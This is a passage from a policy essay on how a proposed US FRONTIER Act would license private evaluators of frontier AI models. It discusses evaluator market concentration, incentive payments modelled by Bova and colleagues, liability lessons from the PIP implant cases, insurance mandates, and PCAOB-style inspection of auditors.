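amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* argues that scarce assessors would shut out new companies. The essay compares a rich company that can keep an assessor on retainer with a laboratory of 12 engineers whose capital may run out while it waits. This overstates the direct effect of the bill, which would require neither an IVO nor an annual audit from so small a laboratory. Nor would the bill make a covered developer wait for an IVO's approval before it released a model.

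The argument is stronger against schemes that require testing before release, as California's November recommendations would. It also applies if large customers or insurers start to demand an IVO's report from every developer. The biggest companies might then book all the good evaluators for years, leaving none for a new developer, and they would gain from keeping those evaluators booked.

### Getting more evaluators without more leniency

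More evaluators would shorten the queues and make each evaluator easier to replace, but they would also make it easier for developers to find a lenient one. At the 10 per cent error rate used earlier, a developer that can hide refusals gets an unsafe model past at least one of four independent evaluators 34 per cent of the time. With eight evaluators, the figure is 57 per cent. If there are still only six developers, eight evaluators would also average fewer than one client each, so all of them would be under strong pressure to keep or win one. Adding evaluators would be safer if the government assigned them, because developers couldn't pick the lenient ones.

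Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share, but these work poorly with so few clients. If six developers are the same size, each makes up about 17 per cent of the market. A 25 per cent cap would allow each evaluator only one client, so the market would need six evaluators, each of which would lose all its income if its client left. A 34 per cent cap would allow two clients each and require only three evaluators, but if one lost its licence, the other two couldn't take its clients without exceeding the cap. Their other suggestion, rules to make switching cheaper, seems more useful. The essay by amuse on X proposes letting a developer carry valid evidence from one evaluator to the next, and the bill would already require developers and IVOs to keep the material behind each report for at least five years. The new evaluator should repeat some of the old tests in case the earlier results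 were wrong.

A public evaluator could stand in when a private one failed or had no capacity. The government could then revoke a licence without leaving a developer with no evaluator, and it would need only enough staff for one or two developers at a time. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already develops tests for advanced models. He wants it to supply methods that government and industry could share, but not to be in charge of regulation. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through the 2029 financial year and given it a role in the IVO scheme, but the FRONTIER Act leaves CAISI out.

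A fallback's experts would need regular work on frontier models to keep their skills, so it would have to test alongside private evaluators even when none had failed. It would compete with them for staff, probably at lower salaries. CAISI also belongs to the Department of Commerce, which would license the IVOs and might be slow to admit that one of them had missed something. Representative Josh Gottheimer would go further than a fallback and require the government itself to review the most advanced models. That would make private evaluators less important, but it would mean relying on a single public one.

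Shared testing facilities would reduce the fixed costs that push the market towards a few firms. If $8 million of each evaluator's $10 million in fixed costs paid for secure computers and standard tests that all four could share, sharing them would cut the total cost of evaluating six developers from $52 million to $28 million a year. New evaluators could enter with a good team and a modest budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a related institution that would provide accreditation and funding and protect evaluators' independence. However, a shared facility would be a tempting target for thieves, and evaluators that all used its tests would tend to miss the same faults, so they would still need money to develop their own tests.

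Hadfield and Clark think that cross-border licences could give evaluators the scale they lack at home and let small countries use evaluators they could not support alone. They also favour mutual recognition, in which one country accepts the results when a private evaluator in another country tests against a common standard. Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. This shows some political interest in this direction, though accepting another country's licence is much harder than supporting a statement.

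Facial recognition has developers in many countries, so a global market for evaluating it could be much larger than a national one. For frontier models, the clients in a global market would largely be the same American companies, so an evaluator licensed in ten countries might gain no new clients. A global market would mostly increase the supply of evaluators. British evaluators such as Apollo could serve as IVOs in the United States, and American ones could work for European regulators. Chinese developers would be the obvious source of extra clients, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's evaluators examine its most capable models.

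The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and their independence from the industry. amuse on X calls this review "useful and late", because it would describe a concentrated market after it had formed. But the first report should reach Congress before developers have to retain an IVO, since it is due within a year of enactment and the developers' deadline can't arrive until a year after the first licence. That report might contain little, because few IVOs would have a licence by then, and the GAO could only recommend changes.

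Congress could make the review matter more by having the duty to retain an IVO begin only when the GAO confirms that at least three licensed evaluators have room for every covered developer, with some capacity to spare. Developers would then have a reason to keep the market too small by hiring away the best experts, so the law would also need a final date after which public evaluators would make up any shortfall. In the meantime, published waiting times, which amuse on X also recommends, would show whether new evaluators were entering the market fast enough.

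## Making evaluators bear the cost of their mistakes

Good testing is expensive, and when an evaluator reports no faults, government can't easily tell whether it searched hard or barely searched. Paying every evaluator more doesn't help, since a careless one collects the same increase and keeps more of it as profit. Assigning evaluators to developers removes a reason for leniency, but it doesn't give evaluators a reason to spend more on their tests. They have that reason only if some of their money depends on the faults they miss.

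### A bounty or a payment that government can take back

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model Clark and Hadfield's regulatory market mathematically to compare two ways of paying evaluators. The evaluators move first, and each chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. In the main example, a high-quality evaluator catches an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time and a low-quality one never does. Because high quality costs more, a high-quality evaluator's net profit before any government payment is −1, in arbitrary units, and a low-quality evaluator's is 0.

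Developers see what the evaluator has chosen and then decide how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they take precautions only under a high-quality evaluator.

Developers are tempted to be unsafe because two of them are racing to bring a new capability to market. In the example, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60 per cent chance of a disaster in which it loses the prize. (Bova and colleagues chose the 60 per cent figure as an illustration, not an estimate.) The prize is worth 100 for each period of the race, and precautions cost 1. Two safe developers have equal chances of winning, so each expects 50 − 1 = 49. If one of them skips precautions, it wins the race and expects 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60. If both do, each expects only 30. Each is therefore tempted to skip precautions, even though both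 would do better if both were safe. A high-quality evaluator can remove the temptation. If it slows the developers it catches to half the speed of a safe one, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival expects less than 49.

Government can pay the evaluator a bounty for catching unsafe developers. Alternatively, it can make what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant payment, which every evaluator receives but must give back if government finds that it missed an unsafe developer. With a payment of 1.2, evaluators earn the following:

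| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditionally safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Conditionally safe developers behave well under a high-quality evaluator, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and is left with −1 after its costs. A low-quality evaluator also catches nobody, but it has spent nothing and ends with 0. Raising the bounty can't fix this, because even a bounty of 100 per catch pays nothing to an evaluator that catches nobody. Under the vigilant payment, the high-quality evaluator keeps its 1.2 and earns 0.2 after its costs. The low-quality evaluator has to return the payment because its clients race and it fails to catch them.

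A bounty of 1.2 is too small even when every developer is always unsafe, because evaluators would profit from better tests only if it exceeded 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. A larger bounty might work for a while in a market full of reckless developers. But evaluators would have no reason to keep improving their tests once they had deterred those developers, and new risks could go unnoticed.

Bova and colleagues also object to bounties because an evaluator paid for catching violations may invent or exaggerate them, and may turn developers' safety staff, who would otherwise be its allies, into opponents. They add that a reputation system can work like a bounty if it gives the most trust, and the best contracts, to evaluators that report the most violations. Planted flaws avoid the main problem with bounties, because an examiner can keep planting them however well developers behave. The Gujarat trial's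 flat fees and accuracy-based pay were closer to a vigilant payment than to a bounty.

### How large the payment must be

Call the payment g, the two net profits r_h and r_l (for high and low quality), and the low-quality evaluator's chance of catching an unsafe developer p_l. A high-quality evaluator of conditionally safe developers earns r_h + g. A low-quality one has two unsafe developers to catch and keeps the payment only if it catches both, which has probability p_l², so it expects r_l + g × p_l². Quality pays when

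r_h + g > r_l + g × p_l²

Collecting the terms in g on the left gives g × (1 − p_l²) > r_l − r_h, and therefore

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

The top of the fraction is what an evaluator gains by cutting corners, and the bottom is the chance that it loses the payment as a result. With the values above, the payment must exceed 1 ÷ 1 = 1, so 1.2 is enough. If a careless evaluator caught half of unsafe developers by luck, the payment would have to exceed 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, so 1.2 would be too little.

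### What happened in the simulations

Bova and colleagues then model how 50 evaluators and 50 developers learn from experience. Occasionally one tries a new strategy, and the rest tend to copy whoever earns more. The results give the long-run share of time the market spends in each state.

They focused on what they call the dilemma zone, where developers would collectively do better by being safe but competition makes them unsafe. When skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the zone covers risks of disaster between about 33 and 78 per cent. In the model, faster progress is worth the risk below that range, while above it developers tend to be safe without any evaluator.

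With bounties, evaluators didn't invest, and developers behaved as if the market didn't exist. With vigilant payments, many evaluators in the dilemma zone became high-quality and many developers became safe, but not all did. The payoffs in the table explain why. If developers are always safe, a low-quality evaluator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2, so evaluators stop investing and unsafe behaviour can return. If developers are always unsafe, a high-quality evaluator expects −0.57, so no evaluator wants to be the first to invest.

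By the table's arithmetic, a payment above about 2.8 would get evaluators to invest even then. But a larger payment also worsens what Bova and colleagues call overregulation, in which evaluators slow developers down when the risk is low and society would gain more from speed. Even with a payment of 1.2, a few evaluators stayed high-quality outside the dilemma zone and slightly reduced welfare there. Bova and colleagues recommend keeping the payment only a little above the minimum unless AI threatens people outside the industry.

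That exception matters a lot for frontier AI. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. When Bova and colleagues added harm to outsiders, equal for example to 20 per cent of the social benefit of getting the technology early, overregulation largely stopped being a concern and larger payments became worthwhile.

They also compared the market with a government regulator that was just as good at detection. The regulator ended all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but caused far more overregulation outside it, because it kept investing where evaluators would have stopped. This comparison somewhat favours the market, since a real government could also test low-risk systems less.

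### Shopping, discovery and honest misses

Developers in the model can't leave a strict evaluator for a lenient one. Suppose they could, and a high-quality evaluator had to spend 1 for each developer it was equipped to serve, even if some left. If more than a sixth left, the remaining payments of 1.2 each wouldn't cover its costs, and it would earn less than a careless evaluator earning 0. Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more to evaluators that judge them favourably, and the gap between −1 and 0 could include that. But that gap is fixed in the model, and in a real market it would widen as more developers switched to lenient evaluators. Vigilant payments therefore work best when developers are assigned to evaluators, or at least when their ability to switch after a refusal is limited.

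In the model, government also discovers every miss, which would require it to monitor developers itself. If it discovers only some, the minimum payment rises in inverse proportion to the chance of discovery. With the values above, a payment of 1.2 works only if that chance is more than 83 per cent. The payment must exceed 4 if the chance is 25 per cent, and 10 if it is 10 per cent. Government could save money by adding a fine. At a 25 per cent chance of discovery, a payment of 1.2 with a fine of 2.8 deters as well as a payment of 4.

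Fines would be hard on honest evaluators, though. In the model, a high-quality evaluator of conditionally safe developers never misses an unsafe client, because all its clients behave safely. Real evaluators will sometimes have unsafe clients, and an evaluator with a detection rate of 60 per cent will miss four in ten of them. Bova and colleagues want government to withdraw the payment only when the evaluator should have noticed the danger, so someone must decide what a competent evaluator would have noticed.

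They acknowledge that the model leaves out capture. A developer that expects to win a huge market could offer its evaluator more than government would ever pay. The model's 50 evaluators, who copy one another, also poorly represent frontier AI, where perhaps four evaluators would know each of their clients individually.

Later work has extended this research but has not filled all of these gaps. The peer-reviewed version, Bova et al. (2024), presents the scheme as a way to support auditors. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) considered the people who use AI, and described discerning users as "vital" to effective regulation in their paper's title. Users are less help when a model harms people who don't use it. *The Two Genie Game* (2026) cites both pieces of research in its analysis of AI audits, and part of its mathematics has proofs written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check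 them. Such proofs can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but the Gujarat trial is still better evidence of what auditors do when their pay changes.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

When a client or a victim sues a professional for negligence, courts already decide what a competent professional should have noticed. If an evaluator had to compensate the victims of a false approval, government wouldn't need to discover every mistake, because the victims would have a reason to look for them. The longest test of this idea concerns breast implants.

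Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body under EU medical device rules. PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. Some ruptured or leaked. PIP no longer existed, so women sued TÜV.

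Claimants in the breast implant cases had to show what TÜV should have done. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon rejected this defence and awarded about $3,300 to each of 1,700 women. The same year, a German court found that TÜV had not breached its duty of care, according to CMS's *PIP-case* (2017). In 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence also sided with TÜV, holding that it didn't have to take samples or test implants already on sale. Hundreds of women then had to pay back their damages.

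The German case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty of surveillance. But if there are signs that a device may not meet the requirements, the body must take every step needed to fulfil its obligations (Wery, 2017, *Dispositif médical non conforme*). The court left the conditions for liability to national law, and Taylor Wessing (2017), a law firm, asked whether the ruling had created more uncertainty than it removed.

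France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, reopened the French cases in 2018 and sent them to the Paris Court of Appeal. In 2021 that court dismissed many of the claims, including all those from women who received their implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's own account, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). In May 2023 the Court of Cassation confirmed that TÜV was liable because it had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. French courts had granted victims only advances until January 2026, when the Toulon court made the first final awards and ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. The women's lawyer expects a series of similar decisions over the next two years.

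So a certifier can end up paying for a false approval, but in this case the first final awards came 16 years after the implants were withdrawn. Such a long delay weakens the deterrent. The hypothetical evaluator that faces a $20 million loss on discovery is honest when the chance of discovery exceeds 25 per cent. If it pays the whole loss as damages 16 years later, and discounts future costs by 8 per cent a year, the loss is equivalent to $5.8 million today. The chance of discovery must then exceed about 86 per cent to keep the evaluator honest. The people who approved the product may also have retired before the damages are due.

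The courts disagreed for so long mainly because they interpreted a notified body's duties differently. An AI auditor that only has to report whether a developer complied with its own safety framework could use TÜV's defence almost word for word. If legislators want evaluators to answer for missing a dangerous capability, the law should require them to test for it.

A duty that begins only when there are warning signs has another weakness, because an evaluator that examines fewer records will see fewer signs. AI evaluators would also need a minimum duty to examine records, such as a random sample of an agent's transcripts. They could then fairly be held responsible for ignoring any sign of trouble in that sample.

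### Evaluators too small to pay

TÜV was still in business when it had to pay, but a smaller evaluator may run out of money long before it has fully compensated a victim. Koivula and Tlaie describe many AI assessors as relatively small. Under the FRONTIER Act, property damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion, and an evaluator with $20 million could pay only 2 per cent of a $1 billion judgment. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and the threat of a larger judgment does not give it any more reason to be careful.

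Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and that $10 million of extra testing or safeguards each year would lower its annual chance by a tenth of a percentage point. What this saves each party depends on how much that party could be made to pay:

| Who might pay | The most it could pay | Expected saving per year | Worth spending $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small evaluator | $20 million | $20,000 | No |
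| Insurer with a capped policy | $1 billion | $1 million | No |
| Large developer | $50 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| Everyone, including victims | $100 billion | $100 million | Yes |

Unlimited liability would do little to make a small evaluator more careful about catastrophes, but it might drive the evaluator out of business over a smaller mistake or deter it from applying for a licence. Large consulting and accounting firms could bear the risk more easily, so the market might lose the specialists who are best at finding faults. This is a reasonable argument for the FRONTIER Act's protection of licensed evaluators from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. The drawback is that an evaluator would have little to fear except losing its licence, which government may hesitate to revoke when evaluators are scarce.

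A law could instead make evaluators liable for carelessness up to a limit, such as three years of fees, and require them to insure against it. Evaluators would need to pay part of any claim themselves, or the insurance would remove most of the deterrent. Another possibility is to hold back part of each fee for a few years and release it if nobody finds that the evaluator missed something serious. This would work like a vigilant payment, and developers could fund it. But a nonprofit with monthly salaries to pay might need a loan while it waits.

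### Putting insurers in the evaluator's place

In a July 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that government require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer, which can afford more financial risk, would bear that risk and do the job of the IVO. It could employ the same specialists or hire an independent evaluator, who would answer to a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong.

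An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. Because it is exposed to claims for as long as the policy runs, it also has a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to make cover conditional on fixing problems. The developer would remain liable, with no safe harbour, and its victims would be more certain of being paid. Policies would last a year and cover the developer as a whole. The insurer would reassess the risk whenever there was a new frontier training run, an open release of a model's weights or an unexpected capability.

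Weil supports this with the history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Supporters of IVOs often cite UL as a private certifier that works. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, but Weil thinks this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want strict tests. Frontier AI can harm people who never chose it, so he sees a closer parallel in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund and which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

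He also argues that government's job would be much easier, since it would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed the usual rules of conduct. This seems too optimistic. To choose the minimum, government needs some idea of how much harm a model could do. It also has to judge whether an insurer could survive several simultaneous claims, which could easily arise if one attack worked against every leading model.

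Insurance also depends on liability law, because an insurer pays only if its customer has to. When victims can't prove which model contributed to an attack, or which precaution the developer neglected, claims will be rare and premiums low however dangerous the model is. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers reduce harm most under rules that make one party liable without proof of fault. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject, though he says it didn't fund the paper.

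### Pricing a risk without a record

Insurers normally set premiums from past losses, but frontier AI has few. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* considers lack of information the most fundamental problem. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for or whether their claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature, and CSIS says that even then insurers lacked the means of verification they needed to control the risk as well as price it.

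Some insurers are trying to avoid AI altogether. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, said AI was too much of a "black box". These examples mostly concern businesses that use AI, and an insurer with direct access to a developer's models and records would know more. But insurers still couldn't judge how dangerous a model is if the science of evaluation isn't yet good enough for licensed evaluators to do so.

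Weil replies that insurers have never waited for complete data. They covered satellites before there was any history of satellite losses, and pools of insurers covered nuclear reactors from 1957, before any had melted down. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. An insurer can charge more when the evidence is thin, a surcharge Weil describes as a tax on opacity. A developer could reduce it by letting evaluators see more, which would give it a reason to offer the access that evaluators now have to negotiate for. This incentive is perhaps the best feature of the proposal, but it works only if the surcharge is large enough for the developer to notice and no rival insurer offers to waive it.

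Insurers compete for clients too. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have documented insurers that underpriced risks to gain market share, and others that encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Suppose a policy would pay $1 billion for a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The fair premium is $10 million. An insurer that charges $5 million and asks for fewer tests will win the business, and it has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a claim. Its managers could collect bonuses for a decade before anyone learned that the price was too low. Weil's claim that competition makes insurers accurate is much more convincing for frequent, moderate losses, because the mistake would show up within a year or two.

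Even accurately priced insurance can make customers less careful, because they no longer pay for all of their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's monitoring, conditions and prices prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Weil wants developers to keep paying part of every claim, and Trout lists this among the standard remedies.

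Trout concludes that an insurance mandate could make frontier AI safer. He recommends a narrow mandate for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and rejects a broad one with low limits. His mandate would encourage the leading developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. It would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. Since developers in a mutual pay for one another's disasters, each has a reason to insist that the rest are careful. In a post for LawAI, a research institute, Trout adds that an insurer covering most of an industry will fund safety work that no single company would, because it benefits when any company it covers avoids a loss. Having a single insurer would also prevent insurers from competing to be the most lenient. But developers would own the organisation that assessed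 them, and if they all disliked the same expensive test, there would be no other insurer to require it.

### Losses beyond any insurer

Weil limits his main claim to what he calls the insurable layer, the harms that private capital can pay for. No insurer could cover an AI disaster as costly as COVID-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion by an estimate he cites. An insurer has little more reason than a paid auditor to be accurate about losses far above its cap. In the earlier example, a $10 million safeguard was worth only $1 million a year to an insurer with a $1 billion cap. Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

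His other answer is that the same precautions often prevent both kinds of harm. Better protection against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents would reduce both ordinary claims and the chance of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since the containment failures behind it would also matter in much worse cases. The argument is weaker for bioweapon risk, because screening a model for help with pathogens prevents hardly any ordinary claims, and an insurer concerned with those would pay little for it.

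Several proposals would raise more money to cover the largest losses. Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the losses when any one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must after an accident at another company's reactor. He would also let courts impose punitive damages for near misses, scaled to the catastrophe that almost happened. This would punish a developer while it could still pay, though courts would have to estimate how close the catastrophe had been.

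AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. A developer pays investors regular interest, and their money sits in a separate fund as collateral. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the investors lose their money. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims' compensation doesn't depend on an insurer's solvency. Investors would also have to estimate the risk, and the interest they demanded would be public evidence of it. But they would face the same lack of data as insurers, and the contract would have to define the catastrophe clearly enough to prevent years of argument about whether it had happened.

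Government could itself charge developers for the remaining risk. Trout (2024) proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program in which developers would pay a fee that reflects the risk of each training run above a certain size. He recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Effective compute is easier to estimate than the chance of a catastrophe. But if the fee depended on it alone, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a run of the same size. To charge careful developers less, government would still need evaluations it could trust.

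## Government supervision of the evaluators

A government that relies on private evaluations needs its own way to check their quality. In a regulatory market, the agency that grants the licences does this. It has eight main tools, which differ greatly in cost and in what they can detect.

### What each tool can find

Registration is the cheapest form of supervision. It helps government spot an unregistered firm or trace one that changes its name after a scandal, but it provides no information about the quality of any firm's work.

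Under accreditation, an outside body checks an evaluator's staff, equipment and procedures against a published standard, usually during a site visit. This can reveal that an evaluator employs no biologists or keeps no test logs. But the body learns what the evaluator can do, and the evaluator may do less than that for a client it is afraid of losing. Accreditation bodies also commonly charge the organisations they accredit, so they can have the same conflict of interest as evaluators paid by their clients.

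Inspectors can find out what an evaluator did for a particular client by reading its working papers, such as test logs, transcripts, drafts and messages. They might discover that the evaluator reported 2,000 test runs but logged only 200, or that an early draft was much harsher than the final version. They can't use the papers to find a fault that nobody looked for, even if the file is complete. The records need to date from the time of the tests, because an evaluator can tidy up a file after something goes wrong. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without such records and truly independent verification, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late.

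A back-check retests the model itself, so it can catch an incompetent evaluator as well as a dishonest one. It will miss any fault that neither team's methods detect, and a full back-check costs about as much as the original evaluation.

The supervisor can use planted flaws to test evaluators after licensing them as well as before. It asks a developer to hide a known flaw in a model before a routine evaluation and doesn't tell the evaluator, much as New York sent undercover cars to its emissions stations. If the evaluator reports no flaw, the supervisor knows that the evaluator missed one. The test depends on the developer keeping the secret, and a developer that likes its evaluator may warn it.

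When evaluators' reports are published, outside researchers can check them against models that are on sale, but they can't check redacted passages or models that a developer uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish each IVO's report within 30 days and justify any redactions. If a federal or state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review it. The bill would also exempt the government's copies from freedom-of-information requests, so journalists couldn't use such requests to obtain the redacted passages.

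Whistleblowers can report things the files don't record, such as a manager's spoken instruction to stop testing early. They are less useful against honest incompetence, which insiders may not recognise. Anonymity is also hard to preserve in a team of six. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, but it would not require the Under Secretary to review their reports, only those from developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists protection against retaliation for AI whistleblowers in its table of contents, but the bill its sponsors introduced in July includes no such protection.

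Suspending or revoking a licence detects nothing, but it gives evaluators a reason to fear the other tools.

### How many evaluations government must repeat

The hypothetical evaluator described earlier is honest only if a false approval has at least a 25 per cent chance of discovery. Suppose that government relies on back-checks alone, and that each has a 60 per cent chance of exposing a false approval. Then:

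share of evaluations to repeat = chance of discovery needed ÷ chance that a back-check exposes a false approval

This gives 0.25 ÷ 0.60, or about 42 per cent. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of discovery needed | Chance that a back-check succeeds | Share to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 25% | 60% | 42% |
| Discovery costs the evaluator twice as much | 12.5% | 60% | 21% |
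| Skipping tests also saves the evaluator $1 million | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Back-checks are half as effective | 25% | 30% | 83% |
| Back-checks are a third as effective | 25% | 20% | Repeating all of them isn't enough |

Government can repeat fewer evaluations when mistakes also come to light in other ways. If whistleblowers, lawsuits and outside researchers independently exposed 10 per cent of false approvals, government could repeat 28 per cent of evaluations instead of 42 per cent.

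Even so, if evaluating six developers takes 72 specialists, as estimated earlier, repeating 42 per cent of the tests would take about 30 more. Government would have to compete with evaluators and developers to hire them.

Government could hire outsiders for the back-checks, as the Gujarat trial did with engineering colleges. The FRONTIER Act would allow something similar. The Under Secretary could at any time require a developer to obtain an extra assessment, or a licensed IVO to prepare one, to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". Government would then need fewer staff of its own. The bill doesn't require the second assessment to come from a different IVO, but it should. Government would still need a few in-house experts to decide who was right when two evaluators disagreed.

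The government could also concentrate on the most doubtful approvals, such as those of a new type of model or those by an evaluator with one large client. But evaluators may learn which approvals it regards as safe and relax their standards there, so it should check some at random.

### The inspectors of American auditors

American financial auditing is the best-documented case of a public body inspecting private evaluators. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years, and it must publish a report on each inspection. A levy on public companies and brokers pays for it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget.

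Inspectors choose a sample of a firm's audits, mostly by risk and partly at random, and examine the work. The most widely used measure is the share of audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the auditor didn't gather enough evidence for its opinion. It doesn't necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte. The rates below come from Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*:

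| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, the Big Four, fell from 26 to 20 to 8 per cent. The 26 per cent followed lower rates of 12 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

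EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, also sees meaningful progress in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), though it says inspections were never meant to assess a firm comprehensively.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. It calculates that if the Big Four had kept improving at their earlier pace, their 2025 deficiency rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent. The actual fall is too large to be chance, and the PCAOB published no study explaining it, although it had published one on a smaller improvement the year before. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Firms see their reports in draft and can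 ask the board to change them, so one explanation is that some firms got findings removed.

This is admittedly speculation. Audit firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have chosen easier audits to inspect. BDO's rate also fell by 26 points in a single year, which suggests that inspectors weren't just favouring the four biggest firms, although leniency towards all firms would produce the same pattern. Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential.

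A supervisor of AI evaluators could avoid some of this uncertainty. If it planted flaws of similar difficulty every year, it could tell whether evaluators were getting better at finding them. It could also publish how many of its inspectors' findings it dropped after evaluators objected, without revealing the findings themselves.

The evidence that inspections worked is better for earlier years. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the board couldn't inspect because foreign governments refused access. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and allowed less manipulation of earnings. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors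 responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests they trusted the figures more. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that auditors work harder when someone may read their files, though they don't prove that every inspection improves an audit, and countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways.

The board that produced these results has since become weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The blog quotes a law firm's advice that there has "never been a better time" to challenge the board's findings. In 2025 the board completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before its chair left in July, and only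 five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Enforcement Activity* (2026).

The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is changing the inspections themselves. He wants inspectors to spend less time on individual files and more on firms' systems of quality control (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). On 2 November 2026 the SEC approved amendments to the rules for those systems. An earlier proposal would have dropped a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August the board also planned to close its office for investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Reviewing systems is cheaper and can prevent mistakes across a whole firm, but only the individual files show whether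 staff followed the system when an important client objected.

Hadfield and Clark call for a sustainable source of money for supervision. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has one, a levy, but this didn't protect the board because the Securities and Exchange Commission still controlled its budget and membership.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

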